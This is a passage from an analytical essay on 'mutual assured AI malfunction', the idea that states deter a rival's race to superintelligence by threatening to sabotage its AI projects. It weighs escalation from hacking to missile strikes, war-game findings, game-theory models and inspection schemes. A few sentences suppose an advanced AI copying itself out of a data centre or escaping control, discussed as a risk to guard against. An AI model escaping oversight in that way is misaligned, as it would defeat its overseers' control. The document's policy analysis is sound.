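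Doubt about the threat from superintelligence could also prevent escalation to physical strikes. According to Rendall and colleagues, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them careless about losing control of AI but less inclined to start a preventive war. A government that believes in superintelligence might still doubt that it would bring domination. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI couldn't give a state much confidence in a disarming first strike. The other side could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and deliver its bombs by means other than missiles, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If he is right, *p* is small. But Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear deterrent could still lead them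 to attack.

Mueller adds that China may not want to stop American research. It could let the Americans reach advanced AI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to steal.

Doubt prevents missile strikes only in some cases. A government with very strong doubts won't bother to hack either. The danger comes from a government that has enough doubt to start with hacking, then loses it as evidence of a recursion comes in.

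The third possibility is a negotiated halt, which is how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Each side could check that the other's missiles were gone. An attacker that demanded a halt to a recursion would need a way to check that it had stopped, and the target would want something in return.

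### From denial to punishment

The target has little reason to agree to a halt if sabotage is the worst thing that can happen to it. Rehman and colleagues argued in their RAND commentary that stopping one's own AI programme is about as bad as losing it to an attack, a point Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state that halts is certain to lose its programme. If sabotage has a 45% chance of success, as in the example, a state that continues has a 55% chance of finishing the project, so it does better by continuing.

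In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis expects that the attacker would have to threaten more than the AI project itself, because hacking would probably only delay it. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis warns is usually less stable and much more likely to escalate out of control.

An attacker whose cyber sabotage has failed can move from hacking to missiles, or from denial to punishment. A missile strike on the training cluster is still denial, because its purpose is to make the project fail. Hacking a bank to make a government give up its AI project is punishment, even though it causes no physical damage. The bank hack may look like the milder choice while bringing far more people into the dispute.

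Abecassis also gives a reason to expect some early cyber attacks to fail. The attacker doesn't know which attacks will be enough, so it may have to try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to find out whether it needs the higher ones.

The argument depends on how much risk the target will accept. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might abandon a project that was likely enough to fail, even if the possible gain was enormous. A government that has to explain a wasted investment of hundreds of billions of dollars may well be cautious, but it may accept more risk if it believes its rival will otherwise succeed first.

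Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its AI project. The threat of sabotage raises the state's security costs and might steer it towards less dangerous methods than a recursion. If the state protected its project, refused to negotiate and continued through several rounds of escalation, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

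They don't say what those steps are, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* the next step after overt hacking is physical attack. Their test of belligerence is also unreliable, because any competent laboratory will tighten its security after a break-in, whether it is seeking world dominance or training an office assistant. A refusal to negotiate is stronger evidence, but a government with no plans to dominate anyone may still refuse to talk to somebody who has just sabotaged its industry.

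### What happens if only missiles are left

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their warning about deterrence that rests on missiles alone may apply even if only some of the threatened states can't hack a particular AI project, or can get in but can't do enough damage. They add that very few cyber attacks have had a large effect, even in wars between states with strong hacking forces. A state with excellent hackers might be content with sabotage, while a weaker neighbour that feared the same project just as much might have to choose between protest and missiles.

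Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe how the attacker might hit the wrong place. If a state has started to hide its most advanced work, its rival may mistakenly believe that a particular data centre is training the most powerful AI so far, and fire on it. A hacker who gets into the wrong data centre will often notice and can leave, but a missile strike gives no such chance to correct the mistake. They also worry that not everyone involved will understand the rules, and recall a saying from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

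In a passage of their RAND commentary that Mazarr later quoted, Rehman and colleagues argue that it will be very hard to know when a rival's AI has reached the critical moment. Each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Effective hacking would reduce this danger only somewhat, because a state with a working cyber weapon still has to decide when to use it. But an attacker that has already lost most of its access can't risk waiting too long, so failed hacking would make it more likely to act early.

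Mazarr does not find the threat of such strikes credible, because neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons. An attacker that had given up on hacking would therefore have to choose between nuclear war and doing nothing. Most governments would presumably do nothing, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to fear the threat.

This seems to conflict with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry, because a threat that nobody would carry out can't cause a war. But whether the threat is credible depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. Stopping a country's entire AI industry might take hundreds of strikes. Interrupting one recursion at one enormous site might take only a few, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily. A small strike like that is more credible, and therefore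 more dangerous. As the target recovered at other sites, though, the attacker would have to strike again, and the number of strikes would grow towards Mazarr's figure of hundreds.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because the nuclear balance discouraged first strikes, while MAIM relies on both sides being constantly ready to make them. He would prefer the United States and China to formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and to combine this with measures that make an attack unlikely to benefit the attacker. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict over AI, by making the industry more resilient. Either approach would try to discourage an attacker from hacking at all, so that it never had to decide what to do when hacking failed.

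### When the target retaliates

Suppose a developer finds the cooling at its main training site disabled, and its government concludes that a rival did it. The rival may consider the attack a limited act in the middle of the escalation ladder, but the government may see it as an attempt to deprive the country of its future security, particularly if the two states are already in a crisis or the attack also cut power to a town.

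The proportionate response to cyber sabotage would be to sabotage the attacker's AI project in return. But the attacker will often be the state that is behind, whose project is less valuable. The leading state may want to threaten something its rival values more, which would spread the dispute beyond AI. It is hard to make credible threats of retaliation against limited or deniable attacks, as the introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues notes, so a government may also be tempted to punish the first attacker it can identify harshly to deter others.

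Both critics and defenders of the strategy cite American statements about nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, from the first Trump administration, as a declaration that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with a nuclear strike. China would then risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project, and that fear could deter it from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements by American generals to argue that a vague red line can still work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyber attack.

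Hendrycks and colleagues list a power plant near a data centre among the possible targets of an overt cyber attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat of retaliation keeps foreign hackers from attacking the American grid, it should also deter them from attacking that plant, which is a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a plant supplying only a data centre is less important than the public grid, so an attack on it would fall below the American threshold for retaliation. But the attacker doesn't know exactly where that threshold is, and Hendrycks and Khoja say this uncertainty makes the threat effective.

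However, the fact that nobody has taken down the grid is weak evidence for either side. Perhaps nobody could, or nobody has yet had a good enough reason. A government that believed its survival was at stake would have a far better reason than any hacker has had, and it might doubt that Washington would start a nuclear war over a private company's computers.

The nuclear threat is also mainly one-sided. China has declared since 1964 that it won't use nuclear weapons first, so an American attack on a Chinese AI project wouldn't face the same declared threat of a nuclear response. The United States may therefore feel freer to hack than China does, whereas the proposal describes a mutual arrangement.

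The United States could also commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. The data centre is safe without any change to its security if the rival believes the commitment. But if the rival thinks it is a bluff and attacks anyway, the United States must either back down or start a much larger conflict over a data centre.

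Undiscovered sabotage could also contribute to a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already compromised its systems. Both governments could then expect to win, the rival because of its hidden access and the target because it doesn't know about it.

### Data centres hit in the Iran war

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that launching missiles at data centres seemed "beyond the pale". In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres, which showed that at least one government is willing to physically attack commercial data centres. The strikes did not start a nuclear war.

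Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings are weak evidence of what would happen if China or the United States struck the other's AI project in peacetime. The war was already under way, so the strikes didn't turn a peaceful dispute violent. The buildings were in third countries, and the reported losses didn't include a frontier training run. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States didn't have to weigh the risk that responding would lead to a nuclear exchange.

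The Iranian strikes fit better with Mueller's point, made in a footnote, that states may attack AI sites in wars that have nothing to do with AI, to pressure the enemy or weaken its economy and armed forces. His example is a war between China and the United States over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make such a war more likely, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In a war like that, either side could fire on a data centre without first trying and failing to hack it. The Iranian strikes didn't test the threshold that matters for MAIM, which is the step from peace to the first missile.

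### Whether the race is the real danger

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger of preventive war comes from the AI race and not from MAIM, the same reply they give to Arnold. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. In TIME, MAIM's proponents describe it as a framework meant to prevent escalation.

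Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction reject the RAND commentary's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that tries to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and its rivals are defending themselves. That may be a good moral argument, but it won't prevent retaliation unless the target accepts it, and a government is unlikely to accept it just after its data centre has been sabotaged.

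Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with the part of the reply that says an AI race could itself undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They think both a race and a regime like MAIM raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but say they can't determine which raises it more. Mazarr disagrees with the premise because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would give a government a good reason to attack.

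With the illustrative numbers from earlier, whether the option of hacking reduces the risk of war seems to depend on whether the government would otherwise fire missiles. In 100 crises where a government is frightened enough to fire, firing at once would lead to 20 wars, at a 20% risk per strike. If the government first tries hacking up to three times, the hacking succeeds in 45 of the crises and the government fires in the other 55, which leads to 11 wars. The hacking attempts add about two more, at a 1% risk each, for a total of 13. In 100 crises where the government would hack but never fire, the hacking leads to about two wars that would not otherwise have happened.

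On these numbers, cyber attacks prevent more wars than they cause if at least about a quarter of the governments would otherwise have launched missiles. This assumes that a failed cyber attack doesn't make a later missile strike more dangerous. If it warned and angered the target enough to raise the risk of war from 20% to 32% per strike, the benefit would disappear even among governments that were certain to launch. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is therefore strongest if many frightened governments would launch missiles at a nuclear-armed rival. Mazarr doubts that they would, as do Wildeford and Delaney.

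## What war games and models of AI sabotage have found

No great powers have yet fought over an AI project, so researchers have no real case to show whether a frightened government's leaders would fire missiles after a failed hack. They have instead used a game in which people play the governments and a mathematical model in which each government chooses the option that best serves its interests.

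### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players play governments or companies and choose their actions each turn, and a facilitator tells them what happens. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis recalls two such exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly, and Abecassis describes the result as stable. Abecassis had never seen a game in which espionage, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development.

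This falls short of what MAIM aims for, because the teams started their projects anyway and treated sabotage as a routine setback. Such a slowdown also doesn't necessarily help the side that is behind. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival 18, and sabotage cuts each one's speed by a quarter. They now need 16 and 24 months, so the lead grows from six months to eight. The trailing state catches up only if it does more damage than it suffers, although both sides gain time for talks.

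Abecassis calls the sample limited and does not say how many games it included. Even ten games would leave much uncertain, because if sabotage halted AI in a quarter of all games, a run of ten without a halt would still occur about one time in 18.

Superintelligence Rising is probably Intelligence Rising, a game its designers describe at length in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on 43 games that three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Games usually had 8 to 12 players, and players included university students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

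In the basic design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among branches of AI and picks two other actions, which can be anything the players think of. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then decides the results, partly by comparing the teams' budgets and their scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

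Cyber operations were widespread, mostly for spying, and theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one side was clearly winning, the loser often ended the race by using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players also fought over Taiwan, which sometimes cut the supply of chips. The shortages slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable, a poor sign for Hendrycks and Khoja's hopes of a long chip blockade.

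The games that ended in military action count against the idea that hacking makes strikes unnecessary, because the players hacked a great deal and still turned to force. But they hacked mainly to steal, so the games hardly tested what happens when a state tries hard to wreck a training run and fails. The games also ended eight months before the MAIM proposal appeared, and no player faced a declared threat of sabotage.

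### Who decides that an attack works

When a team in Intelligence Rising hacks a rival's data centre, the facilitator judges how much damage is plausible. The finding that sabotage slows AI but doesn't stop it therefore partly reflects what facilitators believe. A facilitator who thought training runs were fragile could have produced the opposite result with the same players. Facilitators may also have a practical reason to let research continue, because halting it early would prevent the game from exploring advanced AI.

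Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators' impressions aren't independent, since the facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, wrote the paper and traded lessons along the way. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They drew up the list of recurring storylines by grouping their recollections on virtual sticky notes, so "often" in the paper means a shared impression, not a count.

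The rules also shape how teams behave. Each team has two free actions a turn, so sabotage uses up half of them, whereas a real intelligence agency can run dozens of operations at once. A game lasts about four and a half hours on average, and players near the end don't have to worry about later consequences, which may explain some of the late use of force.

The players may also have struggled to portray China's leaders convincingly. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States, eight were fully remote, and none was held in China. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and playing the Chinese leadership must be harder.

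League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, make a similar complaint about war games generally. Most of the games they reviewed that were presented as analytic had too few control runs and hadn't properly quantified statistical significance. Intelligence Rising made no controlled comparison for MAIM. Such a comparison could involve playing the same crisis many times, telling only half the groups that both states have openly threatened to sabotage any intelligence recursion, and counting how many groups in each half start one.

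Another article in War on the Rocks defends games played only once or twice, on the grounds that they show how and why players reach a decision. On that view, Intelligence Rising is useful because it showed that players who feared losing found reasons to use force, and how often they did so matters less.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run hundreds of short simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Two RAND games from 2026 pose a choice close to MAIM's. Breakwater, from April, concerns preventive attacks when nobody is sure how soon advanced AI will arrive. In Cyber Surprise, from March, participants considered acquiring or disrupting a Chinese model.

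Girven, who works on RAND's "Day After" exercises, lists Cyber Surprise as one of them. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes the format. Participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and advise the president on a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

This exercise is a good way to learn which options American officials would raise and what would worry them, but a poor way to learn whether sabotage works. The committee can recommend disrupting a Chinese model without finding out whether the hackers got in. All the players are American, so no opposing team has to decide whether a failure in its laboratory was an attack. "Acquiring or disrupting" also combines two aims that can conflict, because a committee that wants to copy a model has a reason to leave it running. Mueller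 made the same point about China's interest in American research.

Breakwater examines uncertainty about timing, which affects how long a government can risk waiting after a hack. Suppose a government needs two months to find out whether its attack worked. If it puts the chance of a rival's breakthrough at 5% a month, waiting carries a risk of about 10%. At 30% a month, the risk is 51%. Two governments with the same hacking ability and intelligence reports could therefore behave very differently because one expects superintelligence sooner.

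Other RAND work suggests the same. In Two Moonshots, another exercise in the series, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what makes preventive war more or less likely, without running a game. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, summarizes the RAND research on preventive attack in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

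Intelligence Rising's organisers recruited players largely by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. These players probably take superintelligence more seriously than most cabinets do, so the games may overstate how readily today's governments would attack. They may be a better guide to how a government would act if it had just come to take superintelligence seriously.

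### Sabotage as a Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of formal games, without human players. Root asks which choices are in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two states play once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Invented payoffs illustrate why, with the United States' payoff first in each cell and China's second.

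| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and China reasons the same way, so both sabotage and get 1, when both would have got 3 by cooperating.

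Root then adds three complications and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. They are "wonder weapons" (destabilizing arms that a breakthrough in AGI might bring), repetition, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

The result for repetition is the surprising one, because repetition is the textbook cure for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each state cooperates until the other sabotages it and sabotages for ever afterwards. Let *d* be the chance that there is another round, and let *T* be what a state gets in the round when it sabotages a rival that is still cooperating. With the other payoffs as in the table, cooperation holds if

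*d* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1).

With *T* = 4, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. If a wonder weapon raises *T* to 10, the chance has to be at least 78%. As states in a race to superintelligence get closer to it, the prize grows and another round on equal terms becomes less likely, so repetition could plausibly fail to keep them cooperating. If a pre-emptive strike leaves the victim unable to hit back, the attacker collects 4 in every later round instead of 3, and no value of *d* makes cooperation worthwhile.

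Root's last step is more hopeful. It adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems, which could lead the two states to cooperate on non-proliferation. In the invented game, suppose that each act of sabotage also lowers both states' payoffs by a certain amount because it raises the chance of a shared disaster. Sabotage gains a state exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so cooperation is better in every case if that loss is more than 1, and sabotage is still better if it is less.

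Sabotage might raise the shared risk if a state under attack becomes more secretive and skimps on safety, but this is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, treat fear of a common disaster as a reason to attack. The same danger can therefore lead to more or less cooperation in the model, depending on whether attacks are assumed to make the rival's project more reckless or only to delay it.

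An older RAND model, from 2025, leaves this problem out because it covers states' decisions about whether to accelerate AI development, not whether to sabotage a rival's. The states weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI. A government that fears its rival's project can join the race or hold back.

### If sabotage can fail or be misread

Root adds complications to the basic game, but they don't include attacks that fail or are misread. A payoff table can allow for failure, because the 4 for a lone saboteur could be an average over attacks that work and attacks that don't, but then much depends on that average.

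Suppose a successful attack on a cooperating rival is worth 4, as before, and a failed one is worth 2, because the attacker gets caught and suffers for it. With a chance *q* of success, sabotage is worth 2 + 2*q* on average, which beats the 3 for cooperating only if *q* is above 50%. At the 30% used earlier for a first hacking attempt, sabotage is worth 2.6, so leaving a peaceful rival alone is the better choice. If sabotage is still the best response to a rival that attacks, the game now has two equilibria, one in which both states cooperate and one in which both sabotage. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

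If the critics' doubts about hacking are right, this kind of model gives a less gloomy picture, but MAIM also loses much of its threat.

Misreading the cause of a fault can do great harm in a repeated game, though not in a game played once, where neither side gets to react. Suppose each country has one laboratory like the one in the earlier example, with a 20% chance each month of a serious fault that nobody caused. At least one of the two would have a fault in 36% of months. If both governments treated every fault as sabotage and never forgave it, cooperation would last less than three months on average, even if nobody attacked anything. A government that waited for two or three faults before retaliating would keep the peace for longer, but its rival could get away with an occasional real attack.

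Mutual sabotage is the outcome both in Root's basic game and in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the model's result follows from its payoffs, and the players and facilitators in the exercises may have had similar payoffs in mind.

### Delaney's estimate

Neither the games nor the model gives a probability that sabotage will slow AI down. Delaney gives one, based on three premises, for a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

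| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the US alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| If so, China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| If both hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The credences are one analyst's judgement after collecting the arguments on each side. Delaney puts the first at only 70% partly because Chinese officials may find talk of total dominance hard to take seriously. The second reflects both a strong strategic case for attacking and the psychological and institutional difficulty of starting. The third reflects how much Americans would dislike a major war. The product would be 39% if every credence were ten points higher and 15% if every one were ten points lower.

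Delaying a project by six months is much easier than halting it. If a project is 18 months from superintelligence, sabotage that slows it by a quarter is enough to cause that delay. If it is only six months away, sabotage has to halve its speed. The games in which sabotage only slowed both sides could therefore count as successes by Delaney's criterion, even though Abecassis cites them as evidence that sabotage falls short.

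Delaney multiplies the three credences on the assumption that the premises are "largely independent". The multiplication does not need that assumption if the second and third credences are conditional on the earlier premises, as the wording of the premises suggests. The assumption matters only if Delaney judged each premise more or less by itself. In that case it is a problem because, as Delaney also points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

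Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington would back down, and that China can partly tell whether it would. China then attacks, as the second premise requires, 80% of the time if Washington would back down and 30% of the time if it wouldn't. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all three premises hold rises from 25% to 34%, because China attacks mostly when Washington would back down.

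The product, 25%, is the chance that AI is delayed by at least six months and the United States then gives in. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but that delay is already part of the second premise, so on Delaney's own figures its chance is at least 42%. Under either reading, the 25% covers every kind of attack on Delaney's list, from hacking through assassinations and missiles to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. The chance that hacking alone would be enough must be lower, though Delaney considers cyber attacks the most likely of these actions.

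If the threat of sabotage persuaded Washington never to begin a dangerous project, China would have no reason to attack, no attack would cause a delay, and the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked perfectly. Delaney recognizes that a US government that expected to be attacked and then to back down might do best not to race, or at least not visibly.

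## Whether to leave AI projects open to attack or harden them

Washington would expect Chinese sabotage to succeed only if American AI projects were vulnerable to it, and Washington partly controls how vulnerable they are. Better security makes hacking less likely to work, but it may also make a frightened rival more likely to use missiles. A government that wants MAIM to work without missiles therefore has a reason to leave its own projects somewhat exposed.

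The illustrative numbers used earlier give a rough idea of the trade-off. The rival makes up to three hacking attempts and may then fire missiles. Suppose hardening cuts the first attempt's chance of success from 30% to 10% and the other assumptions stay the same. The table shows outcomes in 100 crises.

| | Projects that survive if the rival never fires | Wars | Projects that survive if the rival fires after hacking fails | Wars |
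|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open project | 55 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Hardened project | 83 | 3 | 17 | 19 |

Hardening saves 28 projects and adds less than one war if the rival would never fire missiles, but it saves six projects and adds six wars if the rival would. The case for leaving projects open to hackers therefore depends on how credible the missile threat is, and several critics doubt it. The table leaves out the outcome MAIM's defenders most hope for, which is that a state never starts a project it knows is exposed.

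### The treaty on missile defences

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for mutual vulnerability on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. A superpower that could shoot down most incoming warheads would have less to fear from retaliation, so its rival might strike before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want formal understandings that states won't fortify their largest data centres. They think fortification would be extraordinarily expensive, and that even rumours of it could alarm a rival.

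A defender of MAIM, commenting under the article by Wildeford and Delaney, goes further and suggests that states that prefer mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing in a few places and disclose what it is used for. The commenter adds that a state could also impose part of this arrangement by threatening to sabotage any project that started building a large underground data centre.

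Satellites could count missile-defence sites and spot a very large excavation, but they can't see a software patch or a cancelled password. A ban on fortifying data centres would therefore be harder to check for defences against hackers than for defences against missiles. This is a problem for MAIM, because its authors hope that cyber sabotage will make missile strikes unnecessary.

The treaty kept cities vulnerable, while both superpowers went to great lengths to protect their missiles in silos and submarines. Leaving an AI project open to attack is more like leaving the missiles unprotected, which is close to Mazarr's complaint that MAIM has the nuclear logic backwards. The treaty also helped to preserve retaliation, so it is a weak precedent for MAIM if MAIM rests on pre-emption, as Hendrycks and Khoja insist.

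The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. MAIM raises the same conflict, because AI projects would have to stay open to attack by a great power while keeping everyone else out.

### Open to one attacker and closed to others

Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to protect their model weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who would publish them out of conviction. They don't want laboratories to try to keep out the most capable states, because they think the attempt would fail, damage the country's own AI industry and raise the risk of escalation. They consider publication worse than theft by a superpower, because it can't be undone and would let anyone use the model to make a biological weapon.

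Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might choose not to pursue security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and hack them more effectively, which would make missile strikes less likely. Delaney gives the opposite advice to people who prefer the race.

Such a policy has some room to work because the best state agencies are far more capable than any terrorist group. But Hendrycks and colleagues also count small pariah states among the rogue actors they want to keep away from dangerous AI, and they mention that North Korea has stolen billions by hacking, so security that stops a terrorist group may not stop North Korea. They also expect AI to put attacks like Stuxnet within reach of people who could not have managed them before. A weakness that only a great power could exploit this year might be open to a criminal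 gang in two years, so a government would have to keep raising security to keep the same people out.

The choice is even harder with insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend programmes against insider threats, but they also list well-placed or blackmailed insiders among the means of sabotage. Vetting and monitoring that catch an employee who wants to publish the model's weights will often also catch one working for a foreign agency.

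Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest safeguards against the AI itself. They advise against attempting an intelligence recursion, but say that anyone who does should cut the system's outside connections so that it can't copy itself elsewhere. They also suggest having AIs search each other's code and data for hidden tampering. Both measures would hinder a foreign saboteur, as OpenAI's decision to train offline probably does. To make sabotage easier for China, a government could hardly ask a laboratory to weaken the barriers around a system that might escape.

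The most workable compromise may be to guard the model weights closely and protect power and cooling only to ordinary commercial standards. A terrorist who shuts down a data centre for a week does much less harm than one who steals a model capable of designing a virus. But strict limits on who can access the weights would also stop most covert tampering, leaving the rival mainly with overt attacks. These are more likely to hurt bystanders, and they cause little delay unless they break equipment.

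### Inspections and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect hacking to sustain deterrence by itself. States can gather information by espionage or agreed verification, and can stop a project by sabotage or with a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and Khoja say verification could eventually "supplement" espionage and sabotage, which suggests they would keep hacking in reserve.

In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing an AI system in the data centre to inspect its code and commands. The AI would report only whether the site was creating a forbidden kind of model. Its report could be a single yes or no, without the secrets that a human inspector would learn. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each would presumably object to one that the other had built.

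The next difficulty is getting a rival to accept inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of a maiming attack provides the leverage. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular, because a state that can't see a recursion without inspections doesn't know when to carry out its threat. The state might avoid this problem by threatening any very large data centre whose owner refuses inspection, since a refusal is easy to observe. But it would then be threatening projects that might be harmless. Abecassis adds that inspections obtained under such pressure would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust them.

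Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. This is a fair objection to relying on inspections alone, since an inspector who finds a recursion still can't stop it.

A joint off-switch could let either of two rival governments stop an AI project without attacking it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the idea but give no design, though one of their proposals against chip smuggling might be adapted for it. Under that proposal, chips would stop working unless they regularly received a new cryptographic authorization. In a joint version, both governments would have to sign each renewal, so either could stop the chips by refusing.

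Requiring the listed chips to have their authorization renewed regularly would do almost everything that hacking struggles to do. Nobody would have to break in, only the listed chips would stop, the delay would last as long as the refusal, and the target would know exactly who was responsible. With weekly renewals, though, a recursion could run for up to seven days after a refusal, equivalent to 70 days of ordinary research at the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example. Daily renewals would cut this to ten days' worth, but a brief network fault could then halt both countries' projects.

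Each government would make a very large political concession by giving its rival the power to halt its most important AI project at any time, including during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. Either government might keep some chips off the list or tamper with the listed ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their chip controls aren't intended to be perfectly secure. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control suits this technology badly. Two governments that trusted each other enough to install the switch would probably need it less. Until governments install such a switch, one that wants to stop a rival's project has to rely on hacking or force.

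### Hardening with a threat of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress so that China wouldn't know when or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about red lines. The policy would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, which MAIM gives up.

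The threat of retaliation could protect projects until the hardening was finished, and the hardening could protect them if China doubted the threat and attacked anyway. The transition would be the most dangerous time. In the example at the start of this section, hardening cuts the rival's chance of stopping a project by hacking from 45% to 17%, so a rival that expected this would have good reason to attack before the work was complete. If the United States was also hiding its progress, the rival would have to guess how long it had left.

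This is roughly why Hendrycks and Khoja say that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They object to secrecy and hardening together, although a state could harden a data centre and still admit inspectors. Inspectors would calm a rival that wrongly suspected a recursion, but would do little to calm one that learned of a real recursion and had no way to stop it.

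Delaney suggests that if the United States is set on racing, it should try to convince China that Washington doesn't plan to crush it. Washington could, for instance, write rules that forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to create a successor without that ban. Delaney expects Washington to be reluctant to limit itself this way. China would also have to believe that nobody could quietly change the rules later.

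### Planning to withstand the race

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, including signs of misuse or loss of control.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
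4. It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt, for example by dispersing computing, protecting infrastructure and practising how to operate when systems fail.

Mazarr considers resilience most important. He wants to recreate the guaranteed retaliation that kept the nuclear peace, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation for a strike. The aim would then be to withstand cyber sabotage, and its failure would be a sign that the policy was working.

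Mazarr admits that promises alone can't solve the problem because there is too little trust. A promise not to hack is nearly impossible to check, since governments prepare such attacks in secret. His advice to conceal and disperse parts of the AI industry would make his second aim harder to achieve if China followed it too. The strategy also depends heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If a recursion put one country far ahead within months, the other would have promised not to stop it. The same promise would prevent a state from intervening if it saw its rival losing control of an AI.

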